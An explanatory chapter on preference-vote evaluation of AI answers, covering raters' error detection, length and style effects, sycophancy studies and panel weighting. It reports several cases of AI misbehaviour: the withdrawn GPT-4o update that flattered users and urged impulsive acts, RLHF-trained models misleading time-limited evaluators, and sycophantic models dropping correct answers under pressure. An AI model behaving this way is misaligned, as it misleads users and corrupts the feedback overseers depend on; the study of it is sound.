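Raters who don't know a fact can often look it up, but it takes time. Łajewska and colleagues let workers open the sources and paid them $3 for ten answers. They based this pay on the US minimum wage, so it covers about two and a half minutes per answer. In that time, workers had to read the answer, pass an attention check, give several ratings and write a comment.

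Many people don't check an answer even when checking takes little effort. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 online participants plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. The requirements were on the same screen as the plan. Participants could ask for changes, and their requests described the error for 38% of the faulty plans. In a version where the assistant first asked clarifying questions, the figure was 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

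Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. But participants opened a source for only 46% of the plans in the first version and 37% in the second, so people's descriptions of their habits are evidently a poor guide to what they do.

In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues had also tried factual errors, which participants could find only by opening a source. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the factual error. Although these numbers are tiny, the researchers used them to decide to leave factual errors out of the main study, because too few people would notice them.

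Raters also have little reason to make an effort, because they lose nothing by missing an error. Zheng and colleagues promised 20 pence for careful answers, but they never mentioned errors and paid everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. A bonus for each error found would probably raise d, but it would also lead raters to proofread, and d would then be higher than among ordinary users.

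### Wording and length

The experiment with assertive answers in the previous section suggested that confident wording makes errors harder to notice, and length may have the same effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations by language models and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

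Participants who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Steyvers and colleagues then showed 179 of the participants explanations of three lengths, with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, participants became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the wording of an answer can raise d as well as lower it.

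*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in a smaller experiment. In it, 24 professionals judged 15 answers to critical thinking questions, each 42 to 150 words long. Seven of the answers had a false conclusion after sound reasoning, so a careful reader could find the error without outside knowledge.

| Length of the faulty answer | Estimated chance that a participant rejects it | 95% confidence interval |
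|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Friedman and colleagues predicted that medium-length answers would do best. But there were only seven faulty answers across three length groups, or two or three per group on average, so one unusually hard question could have produced the difference. The low rejection rates overall are more striking than the differences between the groups. A coin toss would reject half of the faulty answers, so participants who rejected a quarter of the short ones were mostly following the model. They earned $70 an hour, so low pay is probably not the only reason people miss errors.

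People may also relax when an assistant appears to have understood them. Zheng and colleagues found that, among participants who had answered clarifying questions, 37% described an error in a part of the plan the assistant had not asked about, but only 23% described one in a part it had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock herself, then follow her choice but miss the deadline. She may not think to check the date because she sees that the assistant did what she wanted.

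Training on human ratings can make the problem worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a model produce more of the answers people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that this training made evaluators with limited time more likely to accept wrong answers as correct. The study tested models of its time, but training any system on ratings can reward errors that raters overlook.

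### Votes that matched correctness

Raters often prefer the more correct answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), eight people from a university compared pairs of answers to ambiguous questions. They found both answers equally good in 39 of the 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer lowers this to 63%.

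In the model above, a result of 72% with s = 0.5 corresponds to a detection rate of 0.44, so raters can miss more than half of the errors and still usually favour the better answer. However, the correctness scores came from a small language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. The language model was also instructed to reward depth, which readers can see without knowing whether an answer is true. The raters also had background information that settled what the question meant, which ordinary users would not have had.

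Giving raters such information seems sensible, but it will not be enough by itself. The participants in the smart lock experiment had the requirements in front of them and still missed most of the errors.

### Planting errors to measure d

Researchers can measure d directly by planting errors. They take correct answers, change one fact in each without altering the length or tone, and mix the altered answers in with the rest. In the invented study, they might do this for 12 factual questions with ten raters each, which gives 120 chances to notice an error. If raters noticed 48, d would be 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.49.

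How many errors raters notice depends on what counts as noticing. Raters who only have to say whether an answer contains an error can be right by luck, so it is better to ask them to point to the error. But some people notice an error and don't mention it. Zheng and colleagues explained the planted errors at the end and asked participants whether they had noticed them. In the version without clarifying questions, participants said yes for 50% of the faulty plans, although they had described the error in only 38%. Hindsight may explain some of the 12-point difference.

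Asking raters about errors also makes them look for errors, so it is best to ask after the last vote, when they can go back to a few of the pairs without changing their choices.

A study that plants errors also needs unaltered answers, because a rater who calls everything wrong will catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A detection rate therefore applies only to errors of a similar kind and size.

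| Study | Raters | Error | Noticed | What counted as noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | Wrong answer next to a correct one | 61% | Identifying the wrong answer |
| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals | False conclusion after sound reasoning | 25% to 54% | Calling the answer incorrect |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 online participants | Plan that breaks a stated requirement | 30% and 38% | Describing the error in writing |
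| *EduPanel* | Experts | Wrong rating of a teaching video | 44% | Disagreeing with the rating |

Researchers can't assume that these rates hold in other studies. To make planted errors resemble real ones, they can collect mistakes that the two systems made on other questions and plant errors of the same types.

There is also a way to measure the effect of errors without asking about them. Half of the raters see system A's correct answer next to system B's, and the other half see A's answer with a planted error next to the same answer from B. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes in the first group and 36% in the second. Under the model, A keeps only the votes of people who miss the error, so

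d = 1 − (0.36 / 0.60) = 0.40.

This figure measures how many raters noticed the error and changed their vote because of it. It leaves out those who noticed the error and still voted for A. It also takes many votes to estimate precisely. With 60 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the drop of 24 points would run from about 7 to 41 points.

### Leaving the facts to someone else

Someone other than the voters has to check the facts to find out which answers are wrong, because even a precise estimate of d does not show this. Preferably, the checker does not know which system wrote an answer or how people voted. The researchers can then look separately at the pairs in which only one answer is correct.

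Suppose the check finds that eight of the 30 factual questions have one right answer and one wrong answer. If each question gets ten votes and 56 of the resulting 80 go to the right answer, raters chose correctly 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 79%. The other 22 questions, where both answers are right or both are wrong, can't show whether raters reward correctness. A study of two good systems may have very few pairs that can, and researchers may have to add pairs with planted errors.

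Language models can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms. An earlier study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), counted them for an AI checker of published papers on artificial intelligence. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker reported (83%). In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It is therefore better to use several different checkers than one, and to have a person confirm the mistakes they report.

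The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Fact-checkers who go through an answer statement by statement will miss omissions too, unless they first list what a good answer has to mention.

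## What a preference vote measures

Suppose system A wins 58% of the votes on advice questions in the invented study. It is tempting to conclude that A gives better advice, but the argument "raters preferred it, so it is better" depends on four premises:

1. Raters can tell the two answers apart.
2. They vote on what matters.
3. Their first impression matches the benefit they would get later.
4. The majority's choice settles the question.

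All four premises are reasonable for some qualities. Suppose both systems draft a letter to the landlord with the same demands, but A uses short sentences and B uses long ones. The researchers ask which letter is easier to read. Raters can see the difference and know what they are supposed to judge. They experience reading ease while they read, so later events are unlikely to prove them wrong. A company that has to pick one style for all its users has a good reason to pick the one most of them find easier. Votes on tone work in much the same way, because a reply that most readers find rude has the wrong tone for them. The premises are harder to defend when the votes are meant to show which answer is more correct, more useful or fairer.

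### Telling the answers apart

The website LMArena collects preference votes on a very large scale. Visitors type a question, read answers from two models side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes, cast between April and July 2025 on answers from 53 models.

Jung and colleagues selected 2,773 maths prompts with one definite answer and had two AI models check the responses. The models agreed about both responses on 2,143 prompts. For about 490 of these (23%), one response was right and the other wrong. Users chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes were on problems that involved complex formulas or exact calculation, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

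Some of the other 26% of users may not have preferred the wrong answer, because users could also declare a tie or call both answers bad. Jung and colleagues do not say whether they counted such votes. If 15 of the 26 percentage points were ties, 11% of users chose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who named a winner chose the right one. If style favours neither answer, the detection rate in the model from the previous section would be 0.48 with no ties and 0.74 with 15% ties.

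Both responses were right in 67% of the cases, and users still named a winner in 56% of those cases. They may have had good reasons, since one correct solution can explain the steps better than another. Jung and colleagues had a model tag the answers for six style traits, such as conciseness, step-by-step reasoning and the use of headings or tables. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of traits both had, divided by the number at least one had. When users named a winner between two correct answers, the average similarity was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random.

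This suggests that users were reacting to style. Pairs that users rated as ties would have been a better comparison than random pairs, but Jung and colleagues do not report that comparison. They report that 50% of the winning answers were concise and 48% were elaborate. Without the same figures for the losing answers, readers cannot tell whether either trait helped.

The dataset also contains more than 1,000 prompts that consist only of a greeting, such as "hi there". Users named a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% in the dataset as a whole, although the two replies were often almost the same. Jung and colleagues think many of the choices between greetings were arbitrary. Some users may have liked one greeting better, but a single vote from them looks the same as an arbitrary one.

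Arbitrary votes do not reverse a result if the researchers randomise the positions of the answers, but they can hide a real difference. If a share u of the votes is arbitrary and system A wins a share p of the rest, A's overall share is

(1 − u)p + u/2.

With p = 0.6 and u = 0.5, half the raters have a preference and 60% of them choose A, while the other half split evenly, so A wins 55% of the votes. In the invented study, 55% of the 300 votes on one question type was too close to 50% to rule out a tie, so the researchers could miss a clear preference among the raters who had one.

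Researchers can estimate u by showing raters some pairs twice, with the sides swapped. If every vote is either firm or a coin toss, a rater makes the same choice both times with probability 1 − u/2. If raters repeat 80% of their choices, u is 0.4. Some raters will remember the pair and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent, so the true u may be higher.

A result near 50% is especially hard to interpret. Jung and colleagues found 81 prompts about political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side, the other described several views, and the user picked a winner. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 65%, so the result can't be distinguished from an even split. Users may not have cared about the difference, or some may have strongly preferred a balanced answer while others strongly preferred one that agreed with them.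 Showing users the same pairs again could help separate these explanations, because people with firm views would usually make the same choice.

### Voting on what matters

Raters cannot vote against an error they miss, and some vote for a false answer even when they know it is false. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments with 300 online workers in the United States. The answers came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Each participant chose between two answers five times.

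| Experiment | The choice | Participants | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain text, or the same text with true and false statements marked | 74 | 370 | 60.1% chose plain text |
| B | As in A, followed by a question about whether one sentence was true | 75 | 375 | 51.2% chose plain text |
| C | A false answer, or an admission that ChatGPT might not know | 71 | 355 | 69.6% chose the false answer |
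| D | As in C, followed by a question about whether one sentence was true | 80 | 400 | 68.3% chose the false answer |

Versions A and B contained the same false statements, but the marked version crossed them out in grey and put the true ones in underlined bold type. Participants said that the marked version was handier for checking facts and that the plain one looked neater. The choice was therefore not between truth and falsehood, and the 60% result shows that many people chose a neater page over one that made facts easier to check.

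The preference for plain text nearly disappeared when people had to use the information. Once participants in experiment B chose a version, they could no longer see the other one, and they had to say whether a particular sentence was true, false or not a factual statement. Anyone who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The share who chose plain text was 51%, down from 60% in experiment A.

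The same requirement made almost no difference in experiment D. The instructions had already told participants that one of the two answers was false, so they could choose the false answer and still know what to say about it. 85% of those who chose the false answer got the follow-up question right, compared with 92% of those who chose the admission.

Some of the votes were probably careless. In experiment B, 26% of the participants who kept the marked version answered the follow-up question incorrectly, although the markings showed the right answer. The published p-values are too small because the calculation treats each person's five choices as independent. The breakdown by gender reverses the figures for experiment C, listing 247 choices for the admission and 108 for the false answer. This is presumably a labelling mistake, since the abstract and main results both report that most participants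 chose the false answer.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also asked participants what they valued. Their answers conflicted most clearly with their choices in experiment D. On a scale up to 5, participants gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. They still chose the false answer more than two thirds of the time. Experiment A showed hardly any conflict, because participants gave almost equal support to marking false statements (3.81) and to leaving the markings out (3.74).

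The instructions asked participants only which response they preferred, so they may not have been voting on accuracy. None of them had asked the questions or needed the answers, and an admission of ignorance gives such a reader very little to read. Someone who had to act on the answer might choose differently, as the change between experiments A and B suggests.

People's stated priorities are a poor guide to which features they reward when rating answers. Chen and colleagues compared the two in the PRISM data. Before their conversations, participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. Length was not one of the seven, but it was more strongly related to their ratings of answers than any of the eleven other text features the researchers measured. When several models answered the same prompt, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation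 scored 5.6 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer.

For each of the seven qualities, Chen and colleagues had also picked a text feature to represent it. On average, participants who cared more about a quality did not clearly give more weight to its feature. This may be partly because the features were crude. For example, the researchers represented safety by counting phrases that express caution, but an answer can be safe without containing any of them.

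Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Asking raters why they chose an answer is less useful, because their reasons matched the qualities they perceived much more closely than they matched the measured features. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was helpful may describe her impression correctly without realising that the answer's length contributed to it.

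Researchers can therefore learn more by comparing the votes with features of the answers, such as length. Suppose that system A wins 174 of the 300 votes on advice questions (58%) and gives the longer answer on 24 of the 30 questions. It wins 149 of 240 votes (62%) on those 24 questions, but only 25 of 60 (42%) on the six where B's answer is longer. A's lead might then come from length alone. Six questions are too few to be sure, since the 95% confidence interval around 42% runs from 29% to 54%, but the researchers could ask both systems for answers of equal length and repeat the vote.

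### First impressions and later benefit

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small number of users had tried the update first. They seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. The company's standard tests also looked good, but some of the expert testers who talk with each model before its release said it felt slightly off.

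OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were favourable, and completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it was clear that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to restore the previous version on 28 April and later said the launch was "the wrong call".

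OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes this probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

One case does not show that a few testers' unease is generally a better guide than many users' votes. OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. These testers were also more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. User feedback was among the signals the company watched over the following two days, so it may have helped reveal the problem. But the early metrics mostly measured whether people liked an answer at the time, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

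*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how this kind of agreement affects people, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from an online forum, in the role of the person whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight turns.

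| Setting | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who received non-sycophantic ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies as better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that quality ratings were about 9% higher for the sycophantic replies, in a preprint with the same title that covers two of the three experiments.

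Whether the sycophantic replies harmed people depends on who was at fault. For the imagined disputes, the researchers relied on the forum's verdict, which is itself a majority vote. For the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and a person who had done nothing wrong may have had no reason to apologise. The researchers also asked about intentions immediately after the replies, so the experiments do not show how many people later apologised.

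In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend measurably less time with other people.

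In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three chatbots, unlabelled, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. A preference vote would have picked the sycophantic chatbot as the best, and a short study would have missed the small loss of satisfaction. But different people took part in the two experiments, so nobody knows whether those who liked the sycophantic chatbot most were also those whose satisfaction fell.

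A model that defends correct answers can also lose approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create one objective and two sycophantic versions of the same model, and kept a baseline without special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer to 81.9% of the questions, the baseline to 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of the other two to 8.7%.

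Naveed and Fain then assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. For satisfaction, the objective version averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Participants did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal.

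These participants did not knowingly trade accuracy for agreement. The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of contested ones, where there were no accuracy scores to compare. They also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. In another experiment, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whether people had used a more or less agreeable version.

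Changing the question put to raters can change which answer wins. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied answers to personal questions, such as whether to do a PhD. They call an answer oracular if it makes the judgement for the person, for example by telling her to do the PhD. A less oracular answer might give facts about PhD programmes or help her think the decision through. They trained four models to give fewer oracular answers, then showed each of 198 online raters ten pairs of answers, each pairing an original answer with a less oracular one.

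Raters asked which answer they preferred picked the less oracular one 46% of the time. Others, asked to choose as if they wanted to think the matter through and interpret it for themselves, picked it 53% of the time. Each rater answered only one version of the question, so the difference doesn't show anyone changing their mind. If the groups were equally large, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference is about 3 to 11 points. Accounting for the ten votes each person cast would widen it.

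The second question almost describes the less oracular answer, so a 53% share is quite low. The raters were also judging answers to other people's questions, and the researchers did not test whether either kind of answer helped anyone form a view. But if the invented study asked only "Which answer do you prefer?", its result could not show which system is better for people who want to make up their own minds.

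A small study can check some later benefits directly. The day after the vote, the researchers could ask raters to explain from memory why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and compare those who read only A's answer with those who read only B's. For advice, they could recruit tenants whose heating is broken and ask two weeks later whether the landlord has repaired it. Such tenants are harder to find than online raters, and with ten tenants per system, only a very large difference would be convincing. But getting the heating repaired is much closer to the purpose of the advice than winning a vote after a minute's reading.

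### What a majority can settle

For a question with a true answer, a majority can be good evidence. If raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority of 11 raters will be right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will be right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out this result in 1785. But if most people tend to make the same mistake, adding raters makes researchers more confident in the wrong answer. When each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, because the error is hard to notice and the wrong answer reads better, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

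Condorcet's result does not help with a question about values, because there is no agreed answer for the majority to find. Suppose A's and B's answers to the contested questions lean in opposite political directions, and every rater votes for the answer closer to their own opinion. A wins 60% of the votes if 36 of the 60 raters share its leaning, and 40% if 24 do. The answers are the same in both cases, so the result measures the opinions of the panel. Jung and colleagues raise this concern about LMArena, where a single score combines the votes of people with conflicting values. A model may rise in the ranking because it agrees with the largest group of voters, and fall when different people start to vote.

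A vote count also leaves out how much is at stake for each voter. Six of ten raters might slightly prefer a short answer about broken heating because it is quicker to read. The other four might rent without a written contract and need a warning that only the longer answer contains. The short answer wins six to four, although it saves six people a few seconds and could lead the other four to lose their homes. Researchers can ask how strongly raters prefer an answer, but one rater may say "strongly" where another would say "slightly", and these ratings do not establish whose needs should come first.

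With three or more systems, majority votes may not produce a consistent order. Suppose 20 raters rank the systems A, B, C, another 20 rank them B, C, A, and the last 20 rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 40 votes to 20, B beats C by 40 to 20, and C beats A by 40 to 20. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the panel has no favourite. A leaderboard that gives each system a single score will still rank them or show them as tied, and readers will not see that each system loses to another by two to one.

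Votes may be worth using even when they cannot show who is right. A company has to decide how its chatbot will answer a question about banning cars, and following its users' preferences may be fairer than following its managers' preferences. People accept something similar in politics. When a city council votes to ban cars from the centre, the vote decides what the city will do, but the councillors who lost can still believe the ban is a mistake.

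But a council has the authority to decide for the city because residents elected it and can vote it out. Sixty paid raters have no such authority over a chatbot's other users, and most of them do not know that their votes might decide how it talks about politics. A company also may not need to give everybody the same answer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

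If system A wins 60% of the votes on contested questions, the researchers can report that this panel preferred A's answers. If they asked raters for their own opinions before showing any answers, they can also report how those opinions were related to the votes. To claim that A handles contested questions better, they also need to check both systems' answers against written criteria for accuracy and completeness.

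## Who sits on the panel

Who is on a panel can change which system wins, so researchers often recruit raters with different backgrounds. They may do this for any of three reasons, and a panel that suits one can be wrong for another.

### Three reasons to mix backgrounds

Some researchers want the panel to resemble the people who use the system, so that its overall result is close to what all users would say. If 5% of a chatbot's users are professional advisers, a panel of 60 should include three. Three people are too few to show what advisers in general think, but the panel isn't meant to show that.

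Other studies use a panel to catch more kinds of error. Suppose an adviser has a 40% chance of noticing that an answer gives the wrong deadline for a complaint about a landlord, and a layperson has a 5% chance. If raters judge independently, the chance that at least one of three advisers notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. For ten laypeople it is 40%. This kind of panel can be small and quite unlike the users. Averaging its reports makes no sense, because the deadline is still wrong even if 59 of 60 raters miss it.

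Researchers who also want to represent disagreement, for example about banning cars, need enough people from every group that might see the matter differently, and they have to report each group's results separately. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 25 people about how ChatGPT portrays men, women and non-binary people. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. A random sample of 25 from the general population would probably have included no non-binary or transgender people.

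### Knowledge of the subject, of AI and of the problem

"Background" can mean what people know about the topic, how much they have used AI, or demographic traits such as age and ethnicity. Someone who knows the topic well may have little experience with AI, and may not know that language models invent references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists judge answers about their own papers. All had at least ten years of research experience, but only three regularly used language models for scholarly work, and another three rarely used them at all.

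If researchers don't record participants' experience with AI, they may mistake the effect of that experience for the effect of something else. Gaba and colleagues interviewed the non-binary and transgender participants first, then looked for men and women with a similar range of knowledge about AI. Otherwise, a difference between the genders might have arisen only because one group knew more about chatbots.

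Expertise also depends on the question. Someone who advises tenants is an expert on broken heating but a layperson on pensions. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) used raters they call semi-experts, finance professionals who regularly read or write business briefs but are not specialists in every topic. The raters said whether each query was relevant to their own job.

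In one round, 100 of these professionals scored AI-written briefs from 1 to 10, along with versions that a model had revised using other professionals' criticism. On queries relevant to their work, they gave the originals 6.95 and the revised versions 7.48. On other queries, the scores were 6.68 and 6.97. They seem to have noticed the improvement more when they knew the topic from work, but the two gaps differ by only about a quarter of a point, which could be chance. Researchers can ask about relevance in a few seconds per question, and they learn more from the answer than from a job title.

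### The average depends on the mix

Suppose that 12 of the 60 raters in the invented study are professional advisers and 48 are laypeople, and that each rater casts five votes on the advice questions. System A gets 42 of the advisers' 60 votes (70%) and 84 of the laypeople's 240 votes (35%). Its total is 126 of 300 votes (42%), so system B wins.

With 30 experts and 30 laypeople who vote in the same proportions, A gets 52.5% and wins. Nobody's opinion has changed. The result of a mixed panel is a weighted average,

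A's share = e × 70% + (1 − e) × 35%,

where e is the experts' share of the votes. A wins if e is above 43%. With 25 experts among the 60 raters it narrowly loses, and with 26 it narrowly wins.

A panel with equal numbers of experts and laypeople is no more neutral than any other. It gives experts half the weight, though they may be a far smaller share of the users. Reporting only the 42% or the 52.5% also leaves out the most useful finding, that experts and laypeople preferred different systems.

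The winner on LMArena also depends on the mix of voters. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from the site into four groups by prompt language and applied a voting rule that can name several joint winners. With all the votes pooled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only winner. They then looked for the combination of models whose weakest result across the language groups was highest. It contained four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

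### Reweighting

Researchers who know the make-up of their target population can correct the panel's mix afterwards. They weight each rater by their group's share of that population divided by its share of the panel. If 5% of users are experts and 20% of the panel are, each expert's votes count 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 times, and each layperson's count 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 times. A's share becomes 37%. The panel with 30 experts and 30 laypeople gives the same 37% after reweighting, although the two panels favored different winners before it.

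The HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups in the United States and Britain, so that even small groups had enough members. It then reweighted the results to match census data.

Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. A common approximation is

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

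This is the number of equally weighted raters who would give a similarly precise average. For the two panels in the example, it works out as follows:

| Panel of 60 | A's share if 5% of users are experts | Effective raters | A's share if 50% of users are experts | Effective raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 experts, 48 laypeople | 37% | 53 | 52.5% | 38 |
| 30 experts, 30 laypeople | 37% | 33 | 52.5% | 60 |

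Reweighting fails when a group has few or no members on the panel. Among 12 experts, one person who votes differently on every question moves the group's average by up to 8 points. If the experts' votes count for half the total, that person moves the overall result by about 4 points, while a layperson on the same panel can move it by only 1 point.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) had 150 lay participants in the United States, seven of whom (4.7%) were 55 or older. More than a third of American adults are in that age group. If the researchers had reweighted the seven to make up 35% of the panel, each would have counted as much as 11 younger participants, and the results would have been about as precise as those from 49 equally weighted people.

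Weighting a panel to match a population assumes that the people recruited from each group resemble the rest of that group. People over 55 who do paid surveys online are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and giving them more weight does not correct for that. Researchers also may not know what proportions to match. A census describes a country's residents, but a chatbot's users may be younger or better educated.

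### Experts and laypeople on the same questions

Wang and colleagues compared answers that therapists had posted on a public forum with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. They recruited 150 laypeople through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 23 licensed therapists through mailing lists and personal contacts. In the lay group, 60% were under 35, and there were about as many men as women. About two thirds of the therapists were women, and almost half had more than ten years of experience. The researchers did not tell either group beforehand that some of the answers might come from AI.

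Both groups rated the models' answers higher than the therapists' answers on every criterion, including clarity, support and respect. The therapists' ratings are much weaker evidence, however, because there were far fewer of them. Each participant judged answers to three of the 90 questions, so lay participants gave 450 judgements, or five per question, but therapists gave only 69. At least 21 questions received no therapist judgement. Wang and colleagues considered 23 therapists too few for the statistical model they had used for the lay ratings.

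The forum answers may not show therapists at their best. Despite the high ratings, about three quarters of the lay participants would rather ask a human therapist for help, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in therapy.

In medicine, *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and two specialists to 200 questions from patients about weight-loss surgery. A third specialist, who did not know who had written each answer, found the two sets similarly accurate and complete. The researchers then gave 189 patients ten of the questions each. Patients rated the chatbot's answers 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the doctors' answers 3.4. Overall, 64.9% preferred the chatbot and 18.5% the doctors.

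The chatbot's answers were more than twice as long, and the patients' rating combined completeness with satisfaction, so patients may have rewarded length or a friendly tone. But they may also have noticed gaps that mattered less to a specialist, who already knows what a short answer implies. The "expert view" in this study comes from one person. He corrected 13 of the chatbot's answers and nine of the doctors', apparently before the patients saw them, so the study cannot show whether patients would have noticed the errors. Before correction, one of the chatbot's answers left out critical information and could have endangered a patient.

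Other evidence suggests that laypeople do overlook things that specialists notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who vented or asked for advice on Reddit. Among other behaviours, they looked for endorsement, where the reply agrees with the user's account of who is to blame. In 60% of the replies where two clinically trained raters both found endorsement, a majority of lay raters found it too. Replies written in the role of a close friend contained more endorsement than those in the role of a therapist, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful.

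The contrast was similar in *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*. The experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 for one set of questions to 4.3 for others. Ten Italian laypeople, only two of whom had used a language model before, judged every answer trustworthy. They were apparently asked only whether they trusted each answer, so some may have had doubts that went unrecorded.

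For advice questions, researchers could therefore have laypeople vote and a few experts look for mistakes, and then report the two results separately.

### Experts also differ

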